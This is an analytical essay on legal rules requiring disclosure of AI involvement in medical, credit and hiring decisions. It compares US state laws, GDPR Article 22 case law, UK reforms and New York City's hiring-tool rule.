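*Artificial intelligence in trauma care* would require consent for a diagnostic system that works on its own and changes the standard of care, but only notification for a supportive tool with a clinician in charge. The last criterion differs from the others because it concerns the burden of telling patients, not their reasons for wanting to know. Rose defends it by arguing that long consent procedures can confuse patients and interfere with good care. The criterion could also give a busy hospital a reason to tell patients less.

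Stein and colleagues set the minimum one step higher, recommending at least a general written notice for every tool, perhaps on a website. For tools of intermediate risk they recommend assent, meaning that the clinician mentions the tool and the patient agrees to it without a full discussion. Their example is software that records a consultation and drafts the notes, which poses intermediate risk because it captures private speech and can put errors into the record. They recommend informed consent for high-risk tools, and for intermediate-risk tools that would be risky to refuse, such as a chatbot shown to make therapy for depression more effective.

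They would also move a tool up a level if it is unreliable, handles sensitive data or is likely to cause automation bias. Including automation bias lets a rule about advance notice take account of a tool's influence, because a hospital can find out beforehand whether doctors tend to follow the tool.

Hospitals don't have to adopt any of these frameworks. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI have issued joint guidance asking hospitals to disclose AI use that affects patients' care and to obtain consent "when relevant". According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), the commission had not made the guidance a condition of accreditation, though courts may consider it when deciding liability.

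### California and Texas

The two states have very different rules. California's AB 3030, which the Board of Behavioral Sciences still listed as existing law in August 2026, applies to messages, not decisions. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1339.75* (2024), a clinic, hospital or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. The disclaimer goes at the top of a letter, stays on screen throughout an online chat, and comes at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

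The disclaimer is also unnecessary if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law therefore applies a replacement test to each message. It doesn't define review or require the provider to change anything. A doctor can probably omit the disclaimer from an AI-written explanation of a blood test after either checking it carefully or only skimming it, although a patient who gets the skimmed version receives something very close to unsupervised AI.

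The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on diagnosis or treatment, only if they review the records it creates. They must also disclose any such use to their patients, even if they have reviewed the records. The duty doesn't cover AI used for other purposes. The penalty can reach $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* notes that the statute doesn't specify how doctors should disclose.

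A second Texas law took effect in January 2026, but its wording is unclear. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) requires notice whenever a provider uses AI "in relation to health care service or treatment". The provider must give it by the day treatment starts or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. The law takes the content of the notice from a rule about government chatbots, so the notice tells people that they are interacting with an AI system. A patient whose doctor consults software isn't interacting with it. If the law is read broadly, she must still get this slightly inaccurate notice, though a narrow reading would not require any. The law firm Reed Smith calls the language "clunky" and expects the authorities to require notice that consumers are interacting with AI, which doesn't settle whether this patient must be told. Providers can give the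 notice through a hyperlink, and one who breaks the rule has 60 days to fix the violation before the attorney general can sue.

### A radiologist agrees with the software

Suppose software marks a small spot on a scan of a patient's lung. The radiologist agrees that it looks suspicious and recommends a biopsy. She could have come to agree in at least three ways:

- She had already noticed the spot and decided to report it when the mark appeared.
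- She had missed it, and the mark made her look again.
- She had seen it and thought it harmless, and the mark changed her mind.

The software made no difference in the first version but may have been decisive in the other two. Her report would be the same in all three, and she might not be sure herself which version was true.

American consent law probably doesn't require the radiologist to mention the software in any version, because she used it as one input to her own reading. The third version is the closest to Cohen's exception for software that plays an outsized role. If the patient asks whether a computer found the spot, falsely denying it would be risky even in the first version. Rose and Shapiro's framework would probably call for notifying the patient, since a clinician remained in charge. Stein and colleagues would accept a general notice if the software is reliable, but would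 want more if radiologists tend to follow it uncritically.

In Texas, S.B. 1188 requires the clinician to disclose the software in all three versions because she used it to make a diagnosis. The duty falls on her personally, though she may never meet the patient. California's AB 3030 doesn't apply to the mark because the law covers newly created content, which, as LexBlog explains, excludes a prediction about existing data. If the hospital then has generative AI write the letter about the result and nobody reviews it, the letter needs a disclaimer that AI wrote it, but the patient wouldn't learn from the disclaimer that AI may have found the spot.

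If the radiologist had overruled the software and reported a clear scan, Stein and colleagues would not require her to mention the disagreement, because patients expect doctors to exercise that kind of judgment. The software would not have influenced her report. But a patient who knew the software had marked a spot on her lung might well want a second radiologist to look at the scan.

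## Meaningful human involvement in European and British data protection law

In Europe, the hospital probably wouldn't have to tell this patient that software had marked her scan. European data protection law imposes special duties for automated decisions only when no human is meaningfully involved, and a radiologist who reads the scan herself clearly is.

This replacement test is much older than modern AI. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces it to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour solely by automated processing. EU law extended the idea beyond courts in 1995. Since May 2018 it has been in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. California has since adopted its own human involvement test.

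### How "solely" governs disclosure

Article 22 restricts certain automated decisions but doesn't itself require anyone to disclose them. The disclosure duties are in Articles 13, 14 and 15, which refer back to it, so the word "solely" in Article 22 limits all of them. An organisation can work out whether it has to tell someone in four steps:

1. Is there a decision about a person?
2. Does it rest solely on automated processing? This includes profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.
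3. Does it have a legal effect, such as the loss of a benefit, or a similarly significant one? The GDPR's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.
4. If all three answers are yes, the organisation must disclose that automated decision-making exists. It must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences.

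Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person, for example through a job application form. Article 14 applies when it gets the data elsewhere, as credit agencies do. Article 15 applies whenever the person asks. None of the three requires an organisation to tell someone after a refusal, without being asked, that a machine made the decision. According to Rijo, most people who find out do so by using their right to ask.

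If the answer to all three questions is yes, the decision is also unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that describes its decision as solely automated therefore takes on a duty to disclose and may also be admitting a breach, which gives it two reasons to put a human somewhere in the process.

If a human was meaningfully involved, the special duties do not apply. The person can still ask the organisation for a copy of their personal data, which can include a score or a label. In a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that even an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data. But people can only ask for a label if they suspect the organisation might have one.

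### Authority, competence and all the relevant data

The GDPR doesn't define "solely". The usual interpretation comes from the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities, which adopted guidelines in 2017 and revised them in 2018. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the group, endorsed them. Under the guidelines, a human's involvement takes a decision out of Article 22 only if that person:

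- has the authority to change the decision
- has the competence to change it
- considers all the relevant data

A clerk lacks authority if they need a manager's permission to depart from a score, and lacks competence if they don't know what the score measures. A clerk who has both but looks only at the score hasn't considered the relevant data.

The Working Party's guidelines warn organisations that they can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The guidelines treat a loan decision as human when a loan officer makes it on the basis of an automated profile.

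In 2019 the ICO, the British regulator, advised that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). It also advised organisations to watch for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they really assessed its output, because the law may treat their decisions as solely automated.

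These criteria all concern the reviewer's position and conduct, and none measures how much the system influenced the decision. A loan officer with full authority, good training and access to the whole file could still refuse an applicant only because of the score, and the decision would count as human. If a lender lets software refuse applicants who have no income, those decisions are solely automated, even though any loan officer would have refused the same people.

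### SCHUFA and the borrowed score

The Court of Justice made influence part of the test in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit information agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

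This argument would have left nobody responsible for explaining the score, because SCHUFA could have said it had decided nothing and the lender could have said it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score. To avoid this gap, the judges held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

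The SCHUFA ruling moved the test from who signs the decision to how much the signer relies on the score. In the Working Party's loan example, the loan officer's part in the process was enough to make the decision human. Now, if the officer relies heavily on an agency's score, producing that score counts as a decision by the agency, which must explain it to the borrower. The European rule still depends on whether automation has replaced human decision-making, but it now covers some decisions in which a human takes part.

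The judges didn't specify what counts as "strongly", and there are several ways to measure it. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications. An agency gives 200 of the applicants a low score, and the lender refuses 196 of them. The lender also refuses 300 of the other 800 for its own reasons.

- Of the applicants with low scores, the lender refused 196 out of 200, or 98%.
- Across all applications, its decision matched the score in 196 refusals and 500 approvals, or about 70% of cases.
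- If its loan officers would have refused 190 of those 196 people without seeing a score, the score changed six decisions, or 3% of those about low scorers.

The German court's finding resembles the 98% figure, which is the easiest to calculate from a lender's records. But a high refusal rate can also occur because the same unpaid debts affect both the score and the loan officers' decisions. Only the last figure measures influence, and calculating it requires knowing what the officers would have done without the score.

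The phrase also leaves open whether it refers to a lender's general habits or to its treatment of one borrower. The same score might be an automated decision when it goes to a lender that follows it but only information when it goes to one that doesn't, and the agency may not know which lenders follow it. The ruling also concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so the judges didn't have to decide whether the rule covers a bank that builds the same score itself. It would be strange if a bank could avoid the rule that way.

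### What the company has to explain

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what people can learn once a decision meets the threshold. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. She wanted to know how the agency reached that result.

The judges held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, concisely and in terms she can understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. They suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, the customer might learn that she would have passed if she had lived at her address two years longer. If a company says the explanation would reveal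 a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

The ruling settles much of the scholarly dispute that Palmiotto described by recognising a right to an explanation of the particular decision, but only for solely automated decisions. A borrower whose loan officer gave the score a little weight has no right to an explanation under the ruling, though Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to one for some decisions that humans make with AI. The explanation also covers only the score, so it can show which data lowered the customer's score without showing how much the score mattered to the phone company.

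### The Uber and Ola drivers

Credit agencies can point to a separate company that makes the final decision, but ride-hailing companies run both the software and the review. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by British and Portuguese drivers against Uber and Ola, which both have European companies in the Netherlands.

Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud. It said that members of a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases themselves. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal judges didn't. Uber hadn't shown what the reviewers knew or were qualified to judge, and it hadn't spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts. The judges concluded that human involvement in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

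The judges also ordered Ola to explain how it used earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" in automated decisions about drivers. Both companies objected that explanations would reveal trade secrets, but the judges thought that protecting those secrets did not justify the harm that unexplained decisions did to drivers.

The Uber ruling depended largely on evidence. Uber said that humans had been involved, and employees may have opened the cases, but the company had to show that they had done something that could have changed the result. An organisation that keeps no record of what its reviewers considered will struggle to show this, however careful the reviewers were.

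In a later, separate case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over incidents between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaints, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). The fine was also for giving drivers too little information. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said Uber had deactivated drivers "without warning", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine.

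### Deciding and correcting

The Amsterdam judges considered how well Uber's reviewers had done their job, while *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two roles a human can have in a decision. The role is constitutive if the process can't produce a decision without the human. It is corrective if the system decides by default and the human can only step in to stop or change the result. The paper compares the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch.

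Suppose software recommends suspending a driver. In one design, the suspension takes effect only if an employee approves it. In another, it takes effect after an hour unless she blocks it. Her screen might look much the same in both. But if she is away for longer than an hour, drivers flagged in that time keep working until she returns under the first design, while under the second they are suspended as each hour runs out.

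Baum and Laux note that many people read Article 22 as requiring constitutive involvement. But constitutive involvement need not be meaningful. They count a compulsory sign-off as constitutive "however routine" it is, so an employee who approves each suspension in two seconds still has a constitutive role, though her involvement would be token under the Working Party's criteria.

A person can also be meaningfully involved in a decision that would have been the same without her. An employee with the one-hour window might read every file, block a few suspensions and deliberately let the rest go ahead. She is a necessary cause of the outcome for the drivers whose suspensions she blocks. Her role is only corrective for the others, who would have been suspended even if she had done nothing. But she has authority, competence and the relevant data, and she uses them before each decision takes effect,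 so a court could reasonably find that she was meaningfully involved in every case.

Baum and Laux's distinction therefore can't replace the legal test, and they don't claim that it should. It is useful mainly because it is easy to check. An inspector can tell from a system's design what happens when the human does nothing, but it's much harder to tell how carefully that person read a file. If the machine's decision stands by default, a regulator could sensibly treat it as solely automated when the organisation has no record that anyone looked at the case.

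### Reform in Brussels and London

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that would have reworded Article 22. The new wording would have listed when solely automated decisions are allowed and made it easier to claim that a contract requires such a decision. It would have kept the word "solely", so the threshold for disclosure would have stayed roughly the same.

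In March 2026, the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the Commission's change to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a European Parliament draft from June that largely preserved safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on 21 October. They had yet to negotiate with the Parliament, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Article 22 remains unchanged until those talks produce a law.

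Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the new Article 22A, introduced by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This standard previously came from guidelines. Anyone applying it must also consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. The provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

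The larger change is that British organisations may now make most solely automated decisions, though Article 22B still tightly limits those that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. As safeguards, Article 22C requires an organisation to give people information about significant, solely automated decisions it has taken about them. The organisation must also let them comment on the decision, get a human to intervene, and contest it.

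So in Britain the threshold mostly determines what a person learns and can do about a decision, and only occasionally whether the decision is lawful. A company has less to lose by admitting that a machine decides. British law also requires organisations to tell people about a decision after it is taken, even if they don't ask, which the GDPR doesn't clearly require.

Article 22D lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, stating that particular kinds of case do or don't have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to declare that token review in recruitment doesn't count, or that a quick check is enough.

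The Act sets weaker rules for some public bodies. Police, for example, can withhold the information to protect an investigation if they reconsider the decision as soon as they reasonably can, with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision therefore falls outside that definition if an officer has what Baum and Laux call a corrective role, even if the officer never reviews the decision.

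### What the British regulator expects of a reviewer

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), human involvement must be "active and not just a token gesture". The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when doing so can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
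- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

This covers the same points as the Working Party's three criteria but adds a lot about timing and training. The reviewer should meet the criteria for every person. Spot checks aren't enough, because the people whose cases nobody checks have had no human involvement. The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement.

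Some of the ICO's examples are clearly solely automated decisions. In one, an algorithm sets a factory worker's pay for each shift from predictions about his productivity, and nobody reviews the result. In another, a bank uses an automated system to set a customer's credit limit. An employee will look at the decision if the customer complains, but it still counts as solely automated because the bank has already applied the limit by then.

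In another example, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, but that is more open to doubt because the example doesn't describe the review. The manager might have asked about the employee's childcare problems, or merely confirmed that the system had counted five late arrivals. Only the first kind of review would clearly satisfy all five criteria.

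The draft also excludes systems that only apply a rule that a human has set, such as a shop's rule against accepting certain payment cards. By that reasoning, when an employer automatically rejects drivers without a licence, the employer has made the decision. A tool that scores applicants is different, because it evaluates each of them.

The guidance was still a draft in the autumn. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to the ICO (2026). In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version before the end of the year. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO plans to use the guidance in a statutory code of practice, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

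### Uneven practice

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites a government survey of organisations that use AI. In the survey, 84% said they check the AI's outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported, and many of the organisations' tools make no decisions about people. Still, the first two figures suggest that about one in six organisations check outputs but wouldn't call the checking significant.

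In 2024, only 1% of British businesses that handle digital data reported using automated decision-making, compared with 10% of large ones. The ICO points out that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" because a human keeps some role. That is probably accurate in many cases, but the organisations classifying these systems are also the ones that would have to give notice if they counted as automated decision-making.

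Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO worked with more than 30 employers, many of which described their recruitment tools as supporting human decisions. The evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations*. The ICO concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions", as quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI*. The employers volunteered, so they may not be typical, though volunteers are probably more careful than average.

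Central government has a different rule for its own tools. Since 2024, departments have had to publish details, in a public register, of any algorithm with a significant influence on decisions that affect the public, whether or not a human makes the decision. This rule is closer to a contribution test than to Article 22A. By November 2025 the register listed more than 100 systems, including tools for detecting welfare fraud and choosing whom to investigate over tax. The register shows that a department uses a tool, but not whether the tool flagged a particular claimant.

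### Whether the rule rewards token reviewers

In 2017, before the GDPR applied, Sandra Wachter and colleagues warned that the word "solely" could let an organisation avoid the rules by giving a human a nominal role. The organisation would save the cost of real review, and the affected person would lose both the notice and the right to contest the decision, which might leave her worse off than if the decision had been openly automated.

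Regulators reply that giving a person a nominal role doesn't exempt an organisation from the rules, which is a good answer as a statement of the law. The Working Party's ban on fabricated involvement, the ICO's warning about routine agreement and its rejection of spot checks all mean that an organisation with a token reviewer is making solely automated decisions and owes people everything the law requires for such decisions. The Amsterdam judges took the same position against Uber.

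It is less convincing as a description of what happens in practice. Real review is expensive. In the ICO's example of a company with 10,000 applications, one recruiter spending five minutes on each would need 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Avoiding that work is the main reason to buy the software. A company that wants the savings must either disclose that the software decides or claim a level of review that it doesn't provide.

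A false claim of meaningful human review is also hard for the affected person to expose. To argue that the review was only a token one, she has to know that software was involved, and the company withholds that information on the grounds that the review was real. The Uber drivers managed to sue because the loss of their accounts was obvious and a union supported them, advantages that a rejected job applicant usually lacks.

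That leaves most of the enforcement to regulators, who can inspect a company without waiting for a complaint. The EDPB has chosen automated decision-making in recruitment for its coordinated enforcement in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*. Inspectors will be able to compare how often recruiters disagree with a tool and how long they spend on each file. A recruiter may always agree with a tool because the tool is good, but four seconds is too little time to consider all the relevant data in an application.

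Britain's reform may reduce companies' incentive to pretend that a human made a decision. A British company can now admit that its software alone rejects people and continue the practice if it provides the safeguards. In the EU, the same admission could reveal that the practice is illegal. Some incentive to pretend remains in Britain because the safeguards cost money. Neither system rewards a company for disclosing that AI influenced a decision that a human really did make.

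### The four applicants under these tests

Under Article 13 and its British equivalent, the firm that rejected Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev would have to tell every applicant, when they apply, that it uses automated ranking to reject people and roughly how the ranking works. Every applicant must be told because the firm plans to reject the bottom 340 of its 400 applicants without reading their files, and it can't know in advance who they will be. The notice needn't mention the labels or the summaries if a human makes the decisions at those stages.

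Ana's rejection was solely automated because nobody considered her data. It makes no difference that the recruiter pressed the button for all 340 or that somebody chose to read only the top 60. In the EU the firm would need a legal basis for rejecting her this way. The Working Party accepted that automatic shortlisting can be necessary when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications, but the argument is weak for 400. In Britain the firm could lawfully reject her this way, but would have to give her information about the decision and let her ask for a human to intervene.

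Ben's case depends on what kind of review he got, which only the firm's own records could show. If the recruiter understood the tool, read his file properly and was free to ignore the label, a human made the decision and the firm owes him no further notice, even if the label tipped the balance. If she rejects nearly everyone with that label after a glance at the file, her review is probably a formality. The reasoning in the SCHUFA case would then support Ben too, because she would be drawing strongly on the label, though that ruling didn't concern a tool that an employer runs for itself.

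The recruiter wrote down Chloe's rejection before seeing the label, so it was a human decision by any of these standards. Chloe can still ask for a copy of her data, which should include the words "not recommended".

Dev's case fits the rules badly. The recruiter had the authority to choose him and thought about what she read, but she read only the AI's summary. If "all the relevant data" means the application itself, she did not meet that criterion, and his rejection was solely automated, although no software had ranked or rejected him. A court might well find that result too strange and treat the rejection as a human decision made on poor information. Baum and Laux describe his situation better than the statutes do. They distinguish people who form a judgment alongside a machine from those who form it through one, and the distinction does not depend on whether the human's approval is necessary.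 The recruiter's approval was necessary, but everything she knew about Dev had come through the software. Even if he lost the job because the summary omitted something, he would probably receive only the general notice about ranking, a stage he had passed.

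## Hiring and consumer laws that ask whether software replaced human judgment

European law leaves regulators and courts to decide when a decision is "solely" automated. New York City tried to settle a similar question for hiring tools in advance by comparing the weight an employer gives the tool with the weight it gives everything else. California stayed closer to Europe and listed what a human reviewer must do. Illinois set no threshold for how much an employer must rely on AI, so employers there must give notice when they use it in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal.

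### New York City's rule about weight

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies when an employer uses a tool's "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city.

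"Substantially assist" sounds like a contribution test. But the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, gave the phrase a much narrower meaning in a rule that took effect in July 2023. Under the text in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, the law applies only if the employer does at least one of the following:

- relies solely on the output and considers nothing else
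- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a human

The rule can apply even if the tool doesn't make the final decision. In the rule's example, an employer needs an audit for a tool that only screens CVs at an early stage.

The condition about weight is the hardest to apply, because a criterion with a low weight can still determine the result. Suppose an interview counts for 60% of a candidate's total and a tool's score counts for 40%. Two finalists both get 7 out of 10 in the interview, but the tool gives one a 9 and the other a 4. Their totals are 7.8 and 5.8, so the tool's score determines which of them ranks higher. If interviewers give nearly everyone a 7, the tool's scores will determine most of the firm's hires, and the employer can still truthfully say that the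 interview has more weight.

An employer covered by the rule must give notice at least ten business days before using the tool, either on its careers page, in the job posting, or by mail or email. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process "if available", but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

### How an employer can exempt itself

Many recruiters look at a score, read the CV and form an impression without giving either a percentage weight. Their employers can say, and may well believe, that the score was one of several considerations and never the most important. The rule doesn't require employers to record how they reached that view or to announce that they consider themselves exempt.

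Even an employer that uses percentages has some freedom, because it chooses the criteria. Suppose a tool's score counts for 35%, an interview for 25%, references for 20% and experience for 20%. The score outweighs each of the others, so the employer owes notice. If the employer combines the interview and references into a "personal assessment" worth 45%, the score no longer has the largest weight and the employer owes no notice, although no applicant's total has changed. The department might object to such an obvious manoeuvre if it learned about it.

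### What 391 employers posted

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students recorded what 391 employers had published under the law. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

An employer may have posted no audit report because it doesn't use a hiring tool, because it uses one in a way the rule doesn't cover, or because it is breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation that Wright and colleagues call null compliance. The share of the whole group breaking the law could be anywhere from zero, if all 373 employers without an audit report were exempt, to about 95%, if all 373 were using covered tools.

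The number of notices is even harder to interpret than the number of audits, because employers may notify candidates by post or email, which nobody browsing a website would see. The audit summary, however, has to be on the careers page or linked from it.

The study is better evidence of what applicants can find out than of how many employers broke the law. A person applying to these employers would rarely have found an audit or a notice, whatever the reason, and could not have concluded from the absence of one that no software was involved. To estimate how many employers broke the law, researchers would need to know which tools each employer had and how its recruiters used them.

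The published audits may not be typical either. An audit's impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so rates of 40% and 50% give a ratio of 0.8. Nearly all of the audits reported ratios above 0.8, which is a common rule-of-thumb minimum in American discrimination cases. An employer with a poor result has a reason to decide that the audit requirement doesn't cover its tool and leave the audit unpublished, but the ratios would also be high if the tools were fair.

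*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) likewise attributes the law's limited effect to employers being able to decide whether it applies to them. It adds that the city's sample calculation seems to combine data from different jobs and even different employers. An audit could therefore reassure an applicant even if the tool works badly for the job she wants.

### The state's audit of the city

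In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city department found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, and the state's auditors found 17 potential cases that it had missed. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews.

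The 17 cases are only potential breaches, and one company could account for more than one, so they don't give a violation rate. But the gap between one and 17 is evidence that the department was overlooking possible breaches at companies it had already checked, a problem the students' count couldn't show.

According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), non-compliance was particularly hard to identify when employers neither disclosed their AI use nor posted audits, and as a result applicants often don't know that AI tools screened them.

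The department has committed to adopting most of the audit's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper told employers in January 2026 that they may face stricter enforcement. Better inspections should catch employers who rely on a score alone without disclosing it, but they won't help applicants whose employers give the score slightly less weight than the interview, because those employers have no duty to disclose.

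### California's test of human involvement

California's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) belong to its main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with them. The regulations define ADMT as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. As Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* sets out, a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For human involvement, a reviewer must:

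- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

If a reviewer fails on any of these points, the law treats the decision as if no human had taken part. The list closely resembles the European criteria of competence, relevant data and authority.

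According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the rules don't apply to a business if its annual revenue is below roughly $28 million, it handles the data of fewer than 100,000 consumers or households a year, and it earns no more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. The rules cover decisions to provide or deny loans, housing, education, jobs and health care.

A covered business must give what the regulations call a Pre-use Notice, at or before the point when it collects the data it plans to process. The notice must explain:

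- what the business uses the technology for
- which kinds of personal information affect the output
- what type of output the technology produces, and how the business uses it
- whether the output is the only factor, and what part a human plays
- how to opt out, and how the business would then make the decision
- how to request access to information about the technology

A person may still play a part in a decision that the law defines as having no human involvement. For example, an employee who approves every score without opening a file has a role, but not one that satisfies the test for human involvement. An applicant would probably like to be told about that role.

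Job applicants often have no right to opt out. A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out for a tool it uses solely to assess how well people could do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Many applicants will therefore learn that software may reject them but won't be able to refuse its use.

### How California narrowed its rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) raised the threshold for coverage with almost every draft. In 2023 it proposed to cover any system that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part", according to National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November*. By March 2024, the agency's draft (CPPA, 2024) covered technology that replaced human decision-making or would "substantially facilitate" it, meaning that its output was a key factor in the human's decision. In May 2025 the agency changed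 "substantially facilitate" to "substantially replace", and its board adopted that version in July.

This moved California from a contribution test to a replacement test. The final rules don't cover a loan officer who reviews a file properly but refuses the applicant mainly because of a credit score, though both earlier drafts would have.

The revision also removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions. It deleted a duty to notify people after an adverse decision, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025). A rejected person can still learn how the technology processed her data and how the business used the output, but only if she asks.

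The agency said it narrowed the definition because decisions without human involvement carry higher risks, a smaller scope makes the rules simpler to introduce, and other jurisdictions use similar definitions. It added that it might revisit the definition later. StateScoop reports that Governor Gavin Newsom and industry groups had also urged the agency not to over-regulate AI.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* summarises the comments on the revised text, with the agency's replies. Many businesses welcomed a clearer threshold, and some wanted to go further. One commenter argued that the agency could regulate only fully automated systems, but the agency replied that the statute isn't limited to those. Others complained that nobody could review all "relevant" information, and proposed "necessary" instead. The agency kept "relevant" but said that a reviewer doesn't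 have to analyse "all" information. It also refused to exempt the search software that recruiters use to filter candidates by keyword, because an employer could use it to make significant decisions without human involvement.

Critics of the revision argued that it would let companies escape the rules by adding a minimal human step. They pointed out that people tend to rely too much on automated systems, and that businesses had already used this strategy to get around New York City's law. One proposed amendment would have required reviewers to have "sufficient authority, resources, and time". The agency replied that analysing an output already includes taking the time needed to do so, and that a business can't "self-certify" its way out of the rules, because using automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) without complying would break the law.

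California's test looks harder to evade than New York City's. An employer can't satisfy it merely by claiming to give a score little weight. The reviewer must have looked at other information, and software logs can often show whether she opened the file. But the business is still the first to judge whether its own reviewers meet the test, and an applicant who gets no notice can't tell whether a careful human read her application or the business is ignoring the rules. The lack of notices that puzzled researchers in New York could easily recur in California.

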